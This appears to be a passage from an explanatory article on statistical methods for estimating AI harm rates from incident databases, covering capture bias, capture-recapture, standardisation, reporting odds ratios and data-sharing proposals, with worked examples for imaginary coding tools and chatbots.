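To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate was probably right to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from these ranges and classified each draw. After adjusting for draws that disagreed about a trend's direction, they got 58.6% "mitigating", 9.8% "escalating" and 31.6% unclassifiable. With those margins, the harm rate could have fallen by 82% or risen by 73%.

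### Do constant biases cancel?

Comparing a database's counts from two periods can show how harms changed even if nobody knows what share of harms it captures, as long as that share stays constant. If the database captures 5% of harms in both periods, for example, a doubling of its count means that harms doubled.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well a news-based count follows real events. They compared the AI Incident Database's monthly entries on autonomous vehicles with the collisions that companies must report to California. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 would mean that the two series moved in step. Allowing for late news coverage didn't raise the correlation much. They also sorted the months of each series into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared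 with 9.7% expected by chance.

This was a hard test for the database because it never had more than four such incidents in a month, so chance alone would obscure any trend, and because some of its incidents happened outside California or involved supervised Teslas. Still, someone relying on it would have learned almost nothing about whether collisions in California were rising or falling.

The coverage of official counts can change too. In another example, Mengesha and colleagues find that automated vehicle crashes fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to the June 2025 change in US reporting rules.

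### An estimate for each system

Comparing two systems in the same period is harder, because their biases have no reason to match. The analyst needs a capture probability for each system, and can then rearrange the formula for the expected count:

harm rate = recorded count ÷ (exposure × capture probability)

If a manual check shows that some entries are false, the analyst should first remove that share from the count.

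The table below compares two imaginary coding tools. The third row shows the 95% Poisson interval, the range of long-run averages that could plausibly have produced the recorded count if vulnerabilities occur independently.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vulnerabilities | 60 | 12 |
| Commits | 40 million | 10 million |
| Range allowing for chance | 45.8 to 77.2 | 6.2 to 21.0 |
| Capture probability | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
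| Lowest rate per million commits | 45.8 ÷ (40 × 0.9) = 1.3 | 6.2 ÷ (10 × 0.2) = 3.1 |
| Highest rate per million commits | 77.2 ÷ (40 × 0.6) = 3.2 | 21.0 ÷ (10 × 0.05) = 42 |

Tool A has five times as many recorded vulnerabilities as tool B. Dividing by commits alone gives similar rates, 1.5 per million commits for A and 1.2 for B. After the correction for capture, B is probably the more dangerous tool, but its rate could be anywhere from 3 to 42 per million.

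The two ranges overlap only between 3.1 and 3.2, so for the true rates to be equal, A's would have to be at the very top of its range and B's at the very bottom. Calculating the ratio directly is more informative, and it puts B's rate at 1.2 to 27 times A's.

Even this may be too confident, because vulnerabilities often come in bursts. One project or security researcher can produce a dozen at once. Abraham and colleagues found that the variance in their data was 12 to 14 times the mean, whereas a Poisson count's variance equals its mean. Their figure probably describes news reports or adjusted counts, since monthly counts that never exceed four can't vary that much. But even if the variance were only three times the mean, B's rate would be between 0.8 and 42 times A's, so A might be the worse tool.

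The capture probabilities in the example are guesses, as they usually would be in practice. For such cases, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method by the economist Charles Manski, which replaces a single estimate with the full range of results that the missing data allow. The range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. If B's capture probability could be as low as 0.005, the top of B's range would be 420 per million.

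The records also have to use the same unit of counting. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue of AI agent failures in which a malware campaign gets one record, however many victims it had. The catalogue's largest group of records comes from a single research site, and the paper cautions against using the counts to estimate any vendor's risk.

### Estimating what the lists miss

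One way to estimate the capture probability is capture-recapture, which ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose one database lists 60 harms from a chatbot, another lists 40, and 20 are in both. The first database found half of the 40 in the second. If it found half of all harms, the total is:

60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120

The two databases list 80 different harms between them, so both missed another 40.

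*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for this method. The analyst has to match the entries correctly, every case must have the same chance of being found, the population must not change, and the lists must be independent. Matching is harder with the AI databases because they are structured differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and found that they record different fields.

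The bigger problem is that the databases are not independent. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that both of these databases and the OECD's monitor rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. If a chatbot causes 1,000 harms and 100 of them reach the English-language news, two databases might each record 60 of those 100, with 36 in common. The formula then gives 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100, which counts only the harms in the news and misses the other 900.

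The error is even clearer when one list is copied from another. Every incident in MIT's tracker comes from the AI Incident Database, so the formula would give an estimate of zero incidents missing from the database.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that the analyst can look for dependence between them. But this doesn't always work. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) combined three English lists of people who used heroin or crack cocaine: those in treatment, those arrested for possession and those on probation. Together the lists contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have led to the total of 927,000, which was more than three times the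 published estimate and which experts considered infeasible.

This happened because police and probation services refer people to treatment. Jones and colleagues compare this to catching fish in a net, keeping some aside and counting them in the next catch. For AI incidents, a better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as insurance claims. The analyst would still have to argue that the sources were independent, because nobody can test that assumption directly, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out.

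### Adjusting for different kinds of work

Direct standardisation adjusts for case mix by calculating a separate rate for each kind of work and then applying the same mix to every tool:

standardised rate = sum of (share of the standard mix × the tool's rate for that kind of work)

Here are two more imaginary tools, with rates per million commits in brackets:

| | Web services | Other code | All commits |
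|---|---|---|---|
| Tool C | 120 flaws in 30 million (4.0) | 5 in 10 million (0.5) | 125 in 40 million (3.1) |
| Tool D | 12 flaws in 2 million (6.0) | 6 in 8 million (0.75) | 18 in 10 million (1.8) |

Tool D's harm rate is 50% higher than Tool C's for both kinds of work, but D looks safer overall because people mostly use it for low-risk code. With a standard mix of half web services and half other code, C's rate is 2.3 and D's is 3.4. A company that writes 90% web services should use its own mix, which gives 3.7 for C and 5.5 for D.

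If each tool were safer for a different kind of work, the ranking would depend on the mix of work, so a published ranking should state which mix it used. The method also needs enough data in every category. Twelve recorded flaws spread over four languages and three kinds of project would average one per category, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

An analyst can adjust only for differences that somebody has measured. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes a check on the rest, called the E-value. For an observed ratio RR, it is:

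E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Liu and colleagues found 2.3 times as many security problems per commit for Claude as for Copilot, which gives an E-value of 4.0. This means that, to explain the whole difference, some unmeasured feature, such as handling requests from the internet, would have to be at least four times as common in Claude's commits and make security problems at least four times as likely. Effects on risk that large do occur, as in Schreiber and Tippe's data, where ChatGPT's Python files had weaknesses more than six times as often as its TypeScript files. But Claude would also have to do the riskier work at least four times as often as Copilot.

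### When nobody knows how much people use a system

Drug regulators have the same problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but the regulators often don't know how many people took the drug or how many side effects went unreported. They therefore look at whether a side effect makes up an unusually large part of a drug's reports. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Here it is for an imaginary chatbot:

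| | Reports of self-harm | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 | 70 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 900 |

reporting odds ratio = (30 ÷ 100) ÷ (70 ÷ 900) = 3.9

The 95% interval is 2.4 to 6.2. Analysts usually look more closely when there are at least three reports and the whole interval is above 1 (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*).

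The amount of use cancels out. If twice as many people used chatbot X, it would have about 60 reports of self-harm and 140 others, but the ratio would be the same. The capture probability cancels too, as long as it is the same for all of the chatbot's harms.

For the same reason, the ratio can't show which chatbot is more dangerous. If X became twice as harmful in every way, its ratio wouldn't change. If its maker halved the other harms but not self-harm, the ratio would double to 7.7, and X would look worse after becoming safer. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using such ratios to compare drugs.

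Publicity can also distort the ratio. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of the same muscle damage increased for related drugs. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists media coverage and legal cases among the influences on reporting. The lawsuits against OpenAI could prompt people to report self-harm involving ChatGPT while other harms go unreported.

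The measure is most useful as a reason to read the individual reports. If one coding tool's recorded flaws included unusually many unsafe file paths, its maker would know what to test for, even without knowing how many commits the tool had made.

### An index for insurers

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, tried to find out whether incidents involving the most advanced AI were growing faster than its use. They built two indices covering 2023 to 2025:

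- **Incidents:** entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's reports on harmful content, and Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reported child abuse material.
- **Usage:** Gemini's and ChatGPT's user numbers, ChatGPT's daily messages, the tokens that models processed, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double.

Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated this rate leaving out one or two of the data series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

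Leaving out series can show that no single source accounts for the result, but it can't remove a bias that several series share. The researchers suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine news. If the share of incidents that reach the index had fallen from 50% to 10%, that alone would produce the 80% decline.

Several of the company figures don't measure how much harm occurred. A banned account may reflect harm that the company prevented, and bans also rise when companies spend more on detection. Some series have no data for 2023, the year on which the index depends. The only comparison within one company shows much less improvement. OpenAI's actions against harmful content grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about 12%.

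Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". Their analysis is reasonable evidence that use grew faster than recorded incidents, but it combines all systems, so it can't be used to set a premium for a particular one.

### Compared with what?

A company choosing between coding assistants can compare their rates with one another, but one deciding whether to let AI write code at all should compare AI with its programmers, as Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. It would then need to trace and count flaws in human-written code the same way, which the Vibe Security Radar doesn't do.

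Comparing outcomes with and without the system can give a different answer, because AI also changes how much work people do. Suppose programmers introduce 3 vulnerabilities per million commits and an AI tool introduces 2. If a company makes a million commits a year without the tool and three million with it, its vulnerabilities rise from 3 a year to 6, even though the tool is safer per commit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the extra software.

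Without a chatbot, a person might turn to a friend, a doctor, a search engine or nobody. Mengesha and colleagues recommend subtracting the harm a system prevents from the harm it causes. They don't attempt this for self-harm, and it would be very difficult, since a suicide that a chatbot prevented leaves no incident report.

### What each party would have to publish

A fair rate needs data from several parties, because none of them has the whole picture:

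| Who | What they would publish |
|---|---|
| AI providers | Amount of use by product, model version, month and kind of task; how many records they searched for incidents, how they searched and what they found |
| Companies that use AI | Harms, near misses that a person or a check stopped, and how much work the AI did |
| Code-hosting sites | Commits by tool, language and kind of project, with signatures preserved |
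| Incident databases | Whether an entry covers one case or many, links between duplicates, and error rates from manual checks |
| Insurers | Pooled claims, with the amount of AI use they cover |
| Authorities | Anonymised totals from compulsory reports |

Some of this would need new ways to collect and share data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests that researchers work directly with companies that use AI, because public databases don't show how often a system fails without causing harm. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share a database and the US government to run a voluntary, anonymous one, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. Abraham and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that disclose near misses, and deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days for compulsory reports, depending on severity.

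Providers may object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, but they could give exact figures to an independent body that publishes only the rates. Even limited disclosure could narrow the estimates considerably. If tool B's maker let researchers check which known flaws came from its commits, they could see what share of those flaws had reached the list under B's name. If that share were between 10% and 12%, that alone would narrow the range for B's rate from between 3 and 42 per million commits to between 5 and 21.
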